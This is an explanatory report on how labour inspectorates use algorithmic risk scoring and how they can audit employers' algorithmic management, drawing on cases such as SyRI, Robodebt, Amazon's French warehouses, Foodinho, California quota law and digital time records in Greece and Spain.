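On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, even though the system only produced leads. SyRI linked records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and flagged people who might be breaking benefit, tax or labour law. Analysts at the labour inspectorate reviewed the flagged cases before the authorities received a risk report.

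The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a risk report was not a penalty. But it found that a report could seriously affect someone's private life. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to them. As a result, neither the court nor the people flagged could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. Discrimination was a particular concern because the authorities had used the system in poor neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

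Under this ruling, an inspectorate that scores individuals can't justify telling them nothing solely because secrecy helps deter firms its model hasn't flagged. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court went further and gave a citizens' foundation access to the source code of a program that decided who qualified for cheaper electricity. García Rubio doubts that the Spanish ruling extends automatically to inspection, where a legal exception allows some secrecy. But Spain's transparency council has held, in decisions including one about the labour inspectorate, that an agency can't refuse technical information just by citing that exception. She suggests that automated notices may call for more openness than the selection of firms, and that independent auditors should examine whatever has to stay secret.

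Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government compared the income that people on benefits had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, and treated a mismatch as proof of a debt. If it had no payslips, it often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight all year, and so to have claimed too much. People had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

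The government conceded in 2019 that this was unlawful. It had demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people, and it later agreed to repay what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Robodebt used no machine learning and did its division correctly, but it wrongly assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight.

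An automated check on wages could fail in the same way. If a program divided a month's pay by full-time hours, it would wrongly flag an employer for underpaying someone who had taken two weeks of unpaid leave. Averages can also hide violations. Someone who works 60 hours one week and 20 the next averages 40, so a program that checks only the average would miss the excessive week.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. National law can allow exceptions, but only with safeguards. The regulation protects individuals and not companies, as García Rubio notes, so a sole trader could use it to challenge an automated fine but a limited company could not. She also thinks the EU's AI Act is of little help, because its list of high-risk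 systems hardly covers administrative penalties in labour law.

An agency can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a labour inspectorate whose staff nearly always accept a score may be making automated decisions.

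### Does human review work?

Australia's Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces pay and conditions, has taken the opposite approach to Robodebt. It calls its AI "strictly advisory" in a policy reproduced in APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* (2026). Staff check all output and make every decision about compliance, enforcement and workers' entitlements. The Ombudsman uses AI internally for compliance and fraud detection but has identified no high-risk uses. By June 2026 it had trained about 95% of its staff in AI.

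The policy rules out an automated debt notice like Robodebt's, but it contains no figures on how often staff reject what the AI produces. If staff reject almost nothing, the AI may be very accurate, or staff may be approving its output without thinking. The ILO says inspectors should understand why a system selected a workplace and be free to depart from its choice. Inspectors have little real freedom to do so if they have two minutes per case or have to justify every disagreement to a manager.

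From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In Senegal, by contrast, tax inspectors left undone many of the audits selected by an algorithm. Effort may explain much of the difference, since accepting the result saved work for Polish staff but created more for Senegalese inspectors.

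Officials can also be good at noticing mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made their software show some wrong risk scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could do this because they also had the details of the call and the family's records. A labour inspector who sees only a score and a firm's name would have no such information to judge the score by.

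People may also be selective about which advice they follow. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert, but in one experiment they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched an ethnic stereotype. Civil servants who took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. An inspectorate therefore can't assume that its staff will correct a biased model, since they may override it mainly when it goes against their own prejudices.

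*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. It concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that agencies should have to show that the oversight works before relying on it. This requirement seems too strict for inspection leads, where a mistake usually means a wasted visit, but about right for penalties.

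An inspectorate could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them cases with a known error, such as a firm that the software has confused with another of the same name, and counting how many errors they catch. It could also have some reviewers record their own opinion before they see the software's score. If they made better decisions than colleagues who saw the score first, the inspectorate should have all reviewers record an opinion first. Such tests should include cases that the software has cleared, because a wrongly accused employer can object, but workers may never find out that the software has dismissed their case.

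## How do employers use AI to manage workers, and can inspectors check it?

Employers have probably handed more decisions to software than labour inspectorates have. Algorithmic management, in which software makes decisions about workers, is best known from food delivery and ride-hailing. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that it has spread to cleaning, care work and translation. Inspectors still enforce the same rules on hours, pay and safety, but the local manager may be unable to explain why a worker got a particular shift or a warning.

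### What the software does, and what it can breach

A scheduling program forecasts how busy a shop or restaurant will be, usually from past sales, and finds the cheapest rota it can that covers the work. If nobody has entered the legal limits, that rota may well break them. For example, a worker who finishes at 11 p.m. and starts again at 7 a.m. has eight hours off, but EU law generally requires eleven consecutive hours.

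Scheduling can also breach equality law. Deliveroo's Italian system let riders with better attendance records book shifts before the others. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system unlawfully penalised riders for missing work, because it treated every absence alike, including those for legally protected reasons such as illness or a strike.

In a warehouse, a handheld scanner directs each worker to the next item, and software compares the time taken with a target. If the target were 300 items an hour, a worker would have 12 seconds for each. If she spent six minutes going to the toilet and the software counted that time, she would have to work at about 333 items an hour for the other 54 minutes to catch up. Such a target can breach the right to breaks. It can also breach the employer's duty to keep work safe, since people who hurry with heavy boxes get hurt.

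Monitoring supplies the data for most of the other functions. Software can record a worker's location, keystrokes or tone of voice. Privacy law and some countries' labour law limit how much an employer may collect. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025) points out that software can also flag infractions that a human manager would probably have missed, and add up minor ones until they justify discipline.

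Ratings may come from customers or from the software's count of delays and refusals. Customers' prejudices can influence their ratings, as they do in restaurant reviews, so an employer who allocates work by rating may discriminate without meaning to. Ratings can also make work more dangerous. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, that they had accepted unsafe rides because a refusal could lower their rating and put their account at risk.

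Delivery apps often pay by the task, so a rider earns nothing while waiting for an order. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about 1,000 workers surveyed in Paris and Bordeaux earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. This breaks minimum-wage law only if the riders are legally employees, so an inspector often has to settle their status before she can act on their pay. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed.

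Finally, software can warn, suspend or dismiss people. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. Roughly one in seven workers therefore reported losing access to work over something they had not done. Dismissing an employee this way may be unfair under labour law, and in the EU it may also breach the limits on fully automated decisions. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for removing drivers through automated systems.

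### What the OECD asked employers

The broadest figures on employers' use of software to manage workers come from a telephone survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the results for firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos interviewed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms between June and August 2024, according to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026). The survey covered only workplaces with 20 or more people, which leaves out the smallest employers.

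The definition covers any technology that fully or partly automates a manager's traditional tasks, whether or not it is AI. Collecting data on workers counts even if nobody processes the data, so an electronic time clock might qualify. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief on the results, lists 15 uses: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them.

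The table combines figures from the brief with Stan's figures on sanctions. The figures on conversations come from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, the response by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC).

| Share of firms using software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any of the 15 things | 90% | 79% | 40% |
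| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% | 8% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The last row made headlines in September 2026, when Stan's article reported that American employers used software to punish workers at sixteen times the European rate. The numbers agree with the OECD's own summary, which gives an average of 14% for sanctions across the six countries, since one country at 67%, four averaging 4% and one at 1% average 14%.

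But the survey category, "sanction poor work performance", is broader than the headline. It includes partial automation, so the 67% covers firms whose software suggests a warning for a manager to approve as well as firms whose software suspends people by itself. The figure also counts every firm that has such a tool, however rarely it is used, and doesn't measure how many workers these firms have punished.

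The American answers are also strangely uniform, with about 90% of firms using each of the three kinds of tool. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, while European firms most often had three to five. American firms may buy large packages that include all three kinds of tool. American managers may also have been more willing to say yes to a long list read out over the telephone. That willingness is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 67% and 4%, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact ratio.

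The OECD's brief lists regulation as one possible reason for low adoption, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and the relations between them. Stan makes a stronger claim, that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used these tools had at least one concern about them. 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. An inspector who asks one of these managers why a worker got a warning won't learn much. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines or regular audits, and almost two-thirds said it consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC objects that firms mainly consulted managers.

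### Amazon's scanners in France

The French data protection authority examined how Amazon monitored several thousand warehouse workers. Each worker carried a scanner to record the items they stored, picked or packed. Amazon's software used the scans to measure each worker's productivity, inactivity and quality of work, and kept all the measurements for 31 days.

CNIL's own account, *Employee monitoring* (2024), says the authority acted after press reports and also received complaints from employees. Its staff inspected Amazon's offices and two warehouses in November 2019. On 27 December 2023 it fined the company €32 million, and Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The court cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025.

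| Practice | Regulator, 2023 | Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging two items stored less than 1.25 seconds apart | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagging ten minutes or more without a scan | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagging shorter gaps of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping all the measures for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The regulator's main objection was that workers might have to justify any pause, however short. The court examined what set off each flag. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains that the 1.25-second flag applied only to storing items and served to catch mistakes, not to make people work faster. The ten-minute flag applied only to certain tasks, and the flag for shorter gaps applied only right before and after scheduled breaks. ACA-Europe's digest of national rulings, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025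 et janvier 2026* (2026), reports that the court found the three flags did not intrude excessively on privacy or on healthy and safe working conditions.

An inspector who describes a system only in general terms, such as "monitors every pause", may therefore lose on appeal. She needs to record exactly which event triggers each flag, for which tasks, and how the employer uses the flag.

The case also took four years to produce a fine and six to reach a final ruling. A company can rewrite its software many times in that time, so an authority that wants to change working conditions needs a faster remedy, such as the improvement notices that labour inspectors already use.

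The regulator also considered whether Amazon collected and kept more data than it needed, and said that weekly statistics for each worker would be enough for planning, training and appraisal. A labour inspector could ask other questions about the same scanners, such as whether injuries rise when targets rise.

### Foodinho's riders in Italy

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy, and the Italian data protection authority has penalised it twice. In the first case, inspectors questioned the company and learned that its parent company's system calculated riders' pay automatically every 15 days, using settings that Foodinho chose. Riders also had a score, which affected their access to work.

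The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. According to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021), it also ordered the company to check that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate. A Milan court annulled the fine as excessive, but Italy's highest court overturned that decision in 2023 and sent the case back.

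The order left the company to test its own algorithms. That saves a regulator a lot of work, and the company has the data. But somebody else needs to repeat at least part of the test, because a firm testing its own software has an incentive to define discrimination narrowly.

The second case began after press reports that Foodinho had deactivated the account of a rider who had died in a road accident during a delivery. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Foodinho had unlawfully processed the data of more than 35,000 riders and had tracked their location outside working hours, according to The Record's *DeliveryHero subsidiary fined $5.2 million for tracking drivers’ geolocation*. The authority also banned the company from using biometric data to verify riders' identities.

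Outsiders can check location tracking without an employer's help. Technicians can install the company's app on a phone, record what it sends over the internet and see whether it keeps reporting the phone's position after a shift ends. The research group Reversing.works analysed Glovo's rider app this way.

The order covered labour law as well as privacy. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that Foodinho had to prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings and comply with the remote monitoring rules in the Italian Workers' Statute. The company did not contest these measures and chose to pay a reduced fine, according to the Centro Diritti Umani, a human rights centre at the University of Padua. Foodinho said the changes were technically complex, and the authority gave it another 90 days.

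### Warehouse quotas in California

Since January 2022, a California law written for this kind of software has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks required and any penalty for falling short. Employers may not set a quota that keeps workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet, and workers can ask for their own speed data from the previous 90 days.

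In June 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million over two warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. She counted 59,017 violations over roughly five months, at $100 each. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and instead compared workers with their peers.

Comparing workers with their peers can be harder on them than setting a fixed number. Suppose software flags the slowest 5% of a team of 100 each week. It will flag five people even if the whole team speeds up by a fifth, and nobody can know at the start of a shift how fast they must work to avoid being flagged. Requiring a written quota is meant to prevent this uncertainty.

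The Commissioner's main task was also much simpler than the French regulator's. She had to show that workers could be penalised for working too slowly and had not received a proper written description of the standard. She did not have to work out how the software calculated anything, or prove that the pace had injured anyone. A duty to disclose therefore suits an agency without programmers, though an employer can comply by accurately describing a punishing quota to workers. To challenge the quota itself, the agency has to show that the quota prevents breaks or endangers people.

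### What the law lets inspectors see

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives authorities the most specific powers. If a platform controls people's work, the law presumes that they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must explain how their automated systems judge performance and may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

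Platforms must report how many people work through them and on what terms, and labour authorities can ask them for clarification, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements*. Workers can have a person review significant decisions, The Brussels Times reports in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). These reviews could give inspectors records to check.

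Only four of the 27 EU governments put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive, and Cyprus and Malta already had laws granting platform workers employment status.

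Other countries' progress in implementing the EU Platform Work Directive varies a lot. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reports that the Czech draft would make platforms register with the State Labour Inspection Office, and that its main provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Until a country passes its own law, its inspectors generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and have to rely on existing labour and data protection law.

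Governments that are late to adopt the platform work directive may be fined. Simet and Bacciarelli note that in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late. But even if every country adopted the platform work directive, it would not apply to the scanners in an ordinary warehouse, because it covers only platforms.

The EU's AI Act covers employers of every kind, but only if their software counts as AI. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate performance, or allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Employers who use such a system will have to tell workers about it, normally keep its logs for at least six months, and assign someone competent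 to oversee it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an inspectorate would be unwise to rely on them in its plans for 2027. Once they apply, authorities that protect fundamental rights will be able to demand documents about a high-risk system and, if the documents are not enough, ask for a technical test. A labour inspectorate will have this power only if its government has designated it as one of these authorities.

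The OECD warns in its brief that rules on AI cover only some of the software in its survey. A quota set by a programmer can exhaust a worker as much as one that a model learned from data. New South Wales avoids this problem because its law on "digital work systems" covers algorithms, automation and ordinary software as well as AI. A business that uses such a system to allocate work must, as far as reasonably practicable, prevent it from putting workers' health and safety at risk. The business must consider excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, intrusive monitoring and discrimination. Union officials with an entry permit can demand help to inspect a system if they suspect a breach.

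Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) relies on general law instead. Employers must assess the risks of their work and reduce them as far as reasonably practicable, and the HSE expects them to do this for any AI that affects health and safety. This approach covers AI and other software alike. But it gives inspectors no specific rule on digital systems to cite, so an inspector who wants to challenge a target has to show that it creates a risk.

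### How to check a system

Suppose a delivery firm's software gives each rider 100 points, deducts 5 for every missed shift, and lets riders with more than 92 points book shifts a day before everyone else. An inspector suspects that this penalises riders for being ill.

The inspector should start with the logs. She needs the data that went into each rider's score, the score itself, the threshold, what happened as a result, who approved it and which version of the software was running. She will learn more from these records than from the source code, which is often less useful than it sounds, particularly for a machine-learning model, whose behaviour depends on what it learned from data.

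The records an inspector needs may no longer exist. Under the French ruling, employers can't keep every measure of every worker for a month without showing why they need it. That protects workers' privacy, but an inspector who arrives six weeks after a complaint may find only weekly averages, which won't show whether one person missed a break. One answer is to let inspectorates order employers to preserve the relevant data as soon as a complaint comes in. Workers could also request copies of their own data, as they can in California.

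Next, the inspector can test the software by varying the inputs. She enters two imaginary riders who are identical except that one missed two shifts through illness. The healthy rider keeps 100 points, while the other falls to 90 and loses early booking. She then changes the recorded reason from illness to oversleeping. If the score is still 90, the reason for an absence does not affect the score, which is the fault the Bologna court found in Deliveroo's system.

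One pair of riders is enough here because the rule is fixed. With a machine-learning model, the effect of an absence might depend on the rider's age, district or past orders, so the inspector would need hundreds of pairs covering many kinds of rider. She would also need a copy of the system to run them on, because fake riders in a live system would take shifts from real riders. If the software belongs to a parent company or supplier abroad, getting a copy may be the hardest part.

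If a rule allows only a human to dismiss a worker, an inspector can use the logs to check how long managers spend on each decision. A manager who confirmed 400 deactivations in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each, so the software was in effect making the decisions. The inspector can also check how often managers reject the software's proposals, and ask a few managers to explain individual cases.

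Showing that a target causes injuries takes statistics. For example, two warehouses might each have 500 full-time workers and 30 injuries a year. One raises its target from 250 to 300 items an hour, and its injuries rise to 45. The other keeps its target the same, and its injuries rise to 32. The higher target seems to have caused about 13 extra injuries, but the normal year-to-year variation in such a comparison is about 12, so chance could easily explain the result. Data from ten such pairs of warehouses would be much more convincing, with about 130 extra injuries against a normal variation of about 37.

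An inspector who visits one warehouse will rarely be able to prove from injury figures alone that its target is dangerous. An agency that collects targets and injury figures from all of a large employer's sites might be able to, but the employer writes the injury log and may leave injuries out.

Pay software can be easier to check. If a program automatically deducts half an hour for lunch, an inspector can compare the deductions with the times when workers were logged in and scanning. A worker on €15 an hour who works through lunch 220 days a year loses €1,650.

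### Who has the skills to do it

These checks require people who can read a database, design a test and interpret the law, and few inspectors will be able to do all three. The OECD's brief says enforcement depends on labour and data protection authorities having enough capacity, but it doesn't measure whether they do. Nobody seems to have counted how many labour inspectors could carry out a test like the one on the riders' scores.

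The enforcement cases are indirect evidence that the skills to check these systems are mostly outside labour inspectorates. Data protection authorities brought the French and Italian cases and imposed the Dutch fine on Uber. California's labour agency brought its own case, but under a law that did not require it to analyse any software. The Platform Work Directive likewise leaves enforcement of most of its rules on automated systems to data protection authorities, and requires them to cooperate with labour authorities. It also requires governments to train inspectors and give them access to technical experts, but few governments have yet written these requirements into law.

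Labour inspectorates can still do a lot with their ordinary methods. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from Glovo, after Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that its riders were employees. An inspector can judge whether a platform controls people's work from contracts, app screenshots and riders' accounts of what happens when they refuse an order.

A small national team that local inspectors can call in makes more sense for the technical work than training every inspector to analyse algorithms. Many employers buy the same scheduling or monitoring product, so a team that has tested it once can tell every inspector which settings to look for. Inspectors would still have to check the settings at each site, because employers may configure the product differently. At an agency as short of inspectors as OSHA, even a team of ten analysts would compete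 for resources with visits the agency already can't make.

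## What happens when enforcement AI and employers' AI interact?

When inspectors examine an employer's software, they usually work from records it produced. Inspectorates also put such records into their own risk models, and some governments require employers to collect more of them. Software on each side therefore affects what the other side's software records and predicts. Some of these effects are documented, while others are only plausible.

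### Employers' logs as evidence

Employers keep most logs to run the business, so the logs can show violations that nobody meant to record. Scanner logs can show unpaid work before a shift as well as during lunch breaks. If a warehouse pays its staff from 6 a.m. but one worker's first scan is at 5.48 every morning, she works 12 unpaid minutes a day, or 44 hours over 220 days.

Location and app data can also expose false self-employment. Eurofound's *Platform Work Directive* describes a case that the labour inspectorate started over €410,587.71 in unpaid social security contributions for 168 Glovo riders in San Sebastián. Glovo argued that the riders chose their own hours and could refuse orders without penalty, but the labour court ruled that they were employees. Inspectors could use app logs to test a claim like the one about refusals. If riders who refused many orders one week got worse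 shifts the next, and similar riders who accepted their orders did not, then refusing carried a penalty.

In its 2020 ruling on the employment status of Glovo's riders, Spain's Supreme Court treated two features of the company's app as signs that Glovo controlled the work: it tracked riders by GPS and gave them scores based partly on customers' ratings. Glovo ran the app and held the records, but the court relied on how the system worked, which is easier to establish than what thousands of logged deliveries show.

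Larger claims probably depend on the logs themselves. *Spain demands €110m from Uber Eats over ‘false self-employed’ riders* (Mokrani, 2026) reports that inspectors found about 60,000 riders wrongly treated as self-employed. They can hardly have interviewed that many people, so they almost certainly used records of who had worked and when. This is an inference, and some of the records may have come from tax or social security files instead of the company.

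A company that holds the logs can make an inspection slow and difficult. When Spain fined Glovo €79 million in 2022 over 10,614 workers, the labour minister accused the company of obstructing inspectors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spain* (2022). In another case, a judge ruled in June 2025, six years after the inspection, that Glovo had misclassified 3,572 couriers who worked for it between 2015 and 2018, according to Catalan News' *Judge rules over 3,500 Glovo couriers were misclassified as self-employed* (2025). The logs may no longer exist after such a long delay.

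Ordinary time records can help too. Since 2019, Spain has required employers to record when each worker starts and finishes. In 2018 its inspectors found 5,803 violations in 23,102 checks on working time, or 25 per 100. In 2023 they found 14,292 in 35,501, or 40 per 100. The government credits the records for much of this increase, according to an opinion by the Consejo de Estado (2026), Spain's highest advisory body on legislation. But failing to keep the records also became a violation, which would raise the count even if employers treated workers no worse than before. Inspectors may also have become better at choosing whom to check.

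The law can discourage employers from losing records by making them bear the consequences. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1946 that if an employer kept inadequate records, workers could prove their hours by reasonable inference, and the employer then had to disprove that inference. The Spanish union USO proposed a similar presumption in favour of workers. Carmakers objected that an earlier version would have let workers decide for themselves what counted as working time.

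### Cameras on Singapore's building sites

Inspectors who demand proof of compliance give employers a reason to collect more data. Once an employer has the data, supervisors can use it to discipline workers.

Since June 2024, Singapore has required cameras on building sites with contracts worth at least S$5 million. The cameras must cover dangerous work such as excavation, lifting and work more than two metres up. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Video surveillance system (VSS) for construction sector*, contractors must keep footage for at least 30 days, or 180 days after an accident serious enough to report.

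The rule doesn't require AI, but small and medium-sized firms can get a grant only for cameras that have it, according to the ministry's *FAQs for video surveillance system (VSS) for construction worksites* (2024). The grant covers up to half the cost. For a small contractor that has to buy cameras anyway, the cheapest option may therefore be one that analyses its workers' behaviour.

*MOM to implement new video surveillance requirement and increase fines* (Yeo, 2024) describes how a camera can lead to discipline. A camera filmed Muthu Kannan, a construction worker, moving the chin strap of his helmet away from his mouth to have a drink, and his supervisor later warned him not to do it again. The contractor had installed its cameras in 2022, before the government announced the surveillance requirement, so the case is evidence of how employers use footage but not of how the requirement changed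 their behaviour.

Kannan said the cameras had made him and his colleagues more vigilant. The contractor said it now observed four or five hazards a week, down from nine or ten. Another firm reported that safety alerts fell 82% in the six months after it adopted portable AI cameras (Soh, 2026, *Leveraging WSH Technology and Grants in Construction*). Workers probably became more careful, but neither firm had a comparison site. Hazards also change as a building goes up, and workers may learn where the cameras point. The 82% figure comes from the firm and its software supplier, both of which have an interest in a good result.

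The benefit to workers could still be large. Software that detects someone under a suspended load can alert a supervisor in time to prevent a death, and footage can help an injured worker prove that a barrier was missing. Whether workers gain overall depends partly on how supervisors respond to alerts. If a worker is near an open edge, the supervisor might install a guard rail or choose the cheaper option of warning the worker.

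Singapore is also testing a system in which government agencies and contractors share the same AI. The trial covers 14 sites run by seven public-sector agencies, and a central dashboard lets the agencies and their contractors monitor several sites at once. The Ministry of Manpower, which enforces safety law, leads the trial with two other public bodies. If inspectors began to rely on the system's alerts, both they and the contractors would overlook hazards that the software missed. This use is hypothetical, as the trial's stated aim is to produce guidelines for the industry.

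### Digital time records in Greece and Spain

A Greek law of 2021 requires employers to record working hours electronically and send them to the state in real time. Employees can check their own entries in this system, called the digital work card, in an app or on a website, according to the European Labour Authority's *The Hellenic digital labour card* (2024). After a study visit, the European Labour Authority (2023) reported that the head of the Greek inspectorate said the card's main aim was to make sure people were paid for overtime.

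Employers have started to declare far more overtime. In tourism, they declared 1,055% more in May 2025, according to Protothema's *Significant rise in declared overtime in May* (2025). Most of this overtime had probably been worked before but not declared, so workers should now be able to claim pay for it. But the figure comes from the labour ministry's own system, and a declaration doesn't prove that the employer paid.

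The violation rate in Greek inspections has fallen much less than one might expect from the rise in declared overtime. Inspections found violations in 29.1% of cases in 2023, 29.98% in 2024 and 26.97% in 2025, as the card spread to more than two million employees (ot.gr, 2026). Better targeting can keep this rate high even while most employers improve, so the rate is weak evidence of whether the card works.

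Spain's government wants to replace paper time records with digital ones. Under its draft decree, workers would personally enter their start and finish times, breaks and waiting time, and inspectors would have immediate remote access to the records. Inspectors need some of this detail because start and finish times alone can't show whether anyone got a break. But the same detail would show employers how long each worker's breaks lasted.

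The main employers' confederation, CEOE, called this "quasi-police" surveillance. Employers have an interest in opposing closer checks on unpaid overtime, but the Consejo de Estado, which supported the reform's aim, shared some of the concern. It noted that the draft left open whether workers might have to identify themselves by biometrics or clock in on their own phones. It also concluded that the decree would be void, because it would regulate the personal data of some 16.7 million workers without sufficient backing in an act of parliament. The labour law scholar Molina Navarrete was puzzled by how harshly the opinion criticised the government's procedure.

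In July 2026 two ministries agreed on how to answer the objections, according to RTVE's *El Gobierno tramitará la reforma del registro horario en septiembre* (2026). Muñoz reports in *Yolanda Díaz presiona en Moncloa para que el Gobierno apruebe ya* (2026) that by mid-November the labour minister was saying the text was ready and hinting that other ministries disagreed with it. The text was then among up to 200 measures on hold until the result of the general election of 29 November, according to El Español's *El nuevo registro horario y el Estatuto del Becario* (2026).

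Spanish officials have said that an employer may be fined if a worker doesn't clock in, so it has to make sure everyone does and can take internal disciplinary measures. They said only that firms could punish workers who forget, though the headline of El Cronista's *El Gobierno obliga a las empresas a sancionar a los trabajadores* says the government will oblige them to. Still, the risk of a fine gives managers a strong reason to discipline workers. Nobody seems to have counted how many Greek or Spanish workers have received warnings because of a time record.

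### When falsifying is cheaper than complying

A firm that wants a better record can fix the violation or change the record. Suppose fixing it costs 10, falsifying the record costs 3, and the fine for a falsification that comes to light is 20. Let q be the chance of an independent check, meaning one that compares the record with something the employer doesn't control. If such a check always exposes the falsification, a firm that cares only about cost will falsify when

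3 + 20q < 10

which is true when q is below 35%. If a firm that is caught must also fix the violation, its expected cost rises to 3 + 30q, and falsifying pays only when q is below about 23%.

The threshold also depends on how much it costs to falsify a record. With a fine of 20 and no duty to fix the violation, the threshold is 45% if falsifying costs 1 and 5% if it costs 9. Making records harder to alter can therefore deter as much falsification as a large increase in inspections.

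AI may also make it easier for employers to falsify time records convincingly. A manager who invents forty people's hours by hand will tend to repeat the same neat times, which an inspector can spot. A program could vary each entry by a few minutes, match the hours to the shop's opening times and keep everyone just under the legal limit. This is an inference from what the technology can do, since there seems to be no published case of an employer using AI this way.

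Simpler tricks are better documented. Spain's labour ministry says some companies keep two time records, a true one and a false one to show inspectors. A union active in Balearic banks says staff under-report their hours because their employers press them to. In Greece, nearly a third of the violations that inspectors found in July 2025 involved misuse of the digital work card, according to Millet News' *Digital work card* (2025). Some of that misuse may have been carelessness.

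Falsified records can also distort the inspectorate's choice of whom to visit. Greece's risk models draw on data from the work card, according to Millet News' *Labour inspectorate records historic high in 2025*. An employer who tells staff to clock out at five and work until seven keeps the extra two hours off the record, and a model that relies on such records may give the firm a lower risk score, making a visit less likely. How often this happens is unknown.

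A firm can also change its business structure instead of its records. After the union CCOO complained, Spanish inspectors began investigating in 2025 whether Glovo had illegally transferred riders to subcontractors. The union said the subcontractors worked through Glovo's app and had no real organisation of their own (WageIndicator, *Spain investigates Glovo over alleged illegal transfer of workers after union complaints*, 2025). If that is true, the riders' employment records could look correct while Glovo still controlled the work.

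Companies can design software to treat inspectors differently from other users. The New York Times revealed in 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch illegal rides. It showed them a version of the app with cars that did not exist. Those officials enforced transport law, but a labour inspector who tests a rider app from a government office could be deceived in the same way.

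Independent checks become more important as employers' software generates more of the data. A shift plan, a time record and a payslip used to come from different people, so agreement between them was some evidence that they were true. If one program produces all three, they will agree even when the recorded hours are false.

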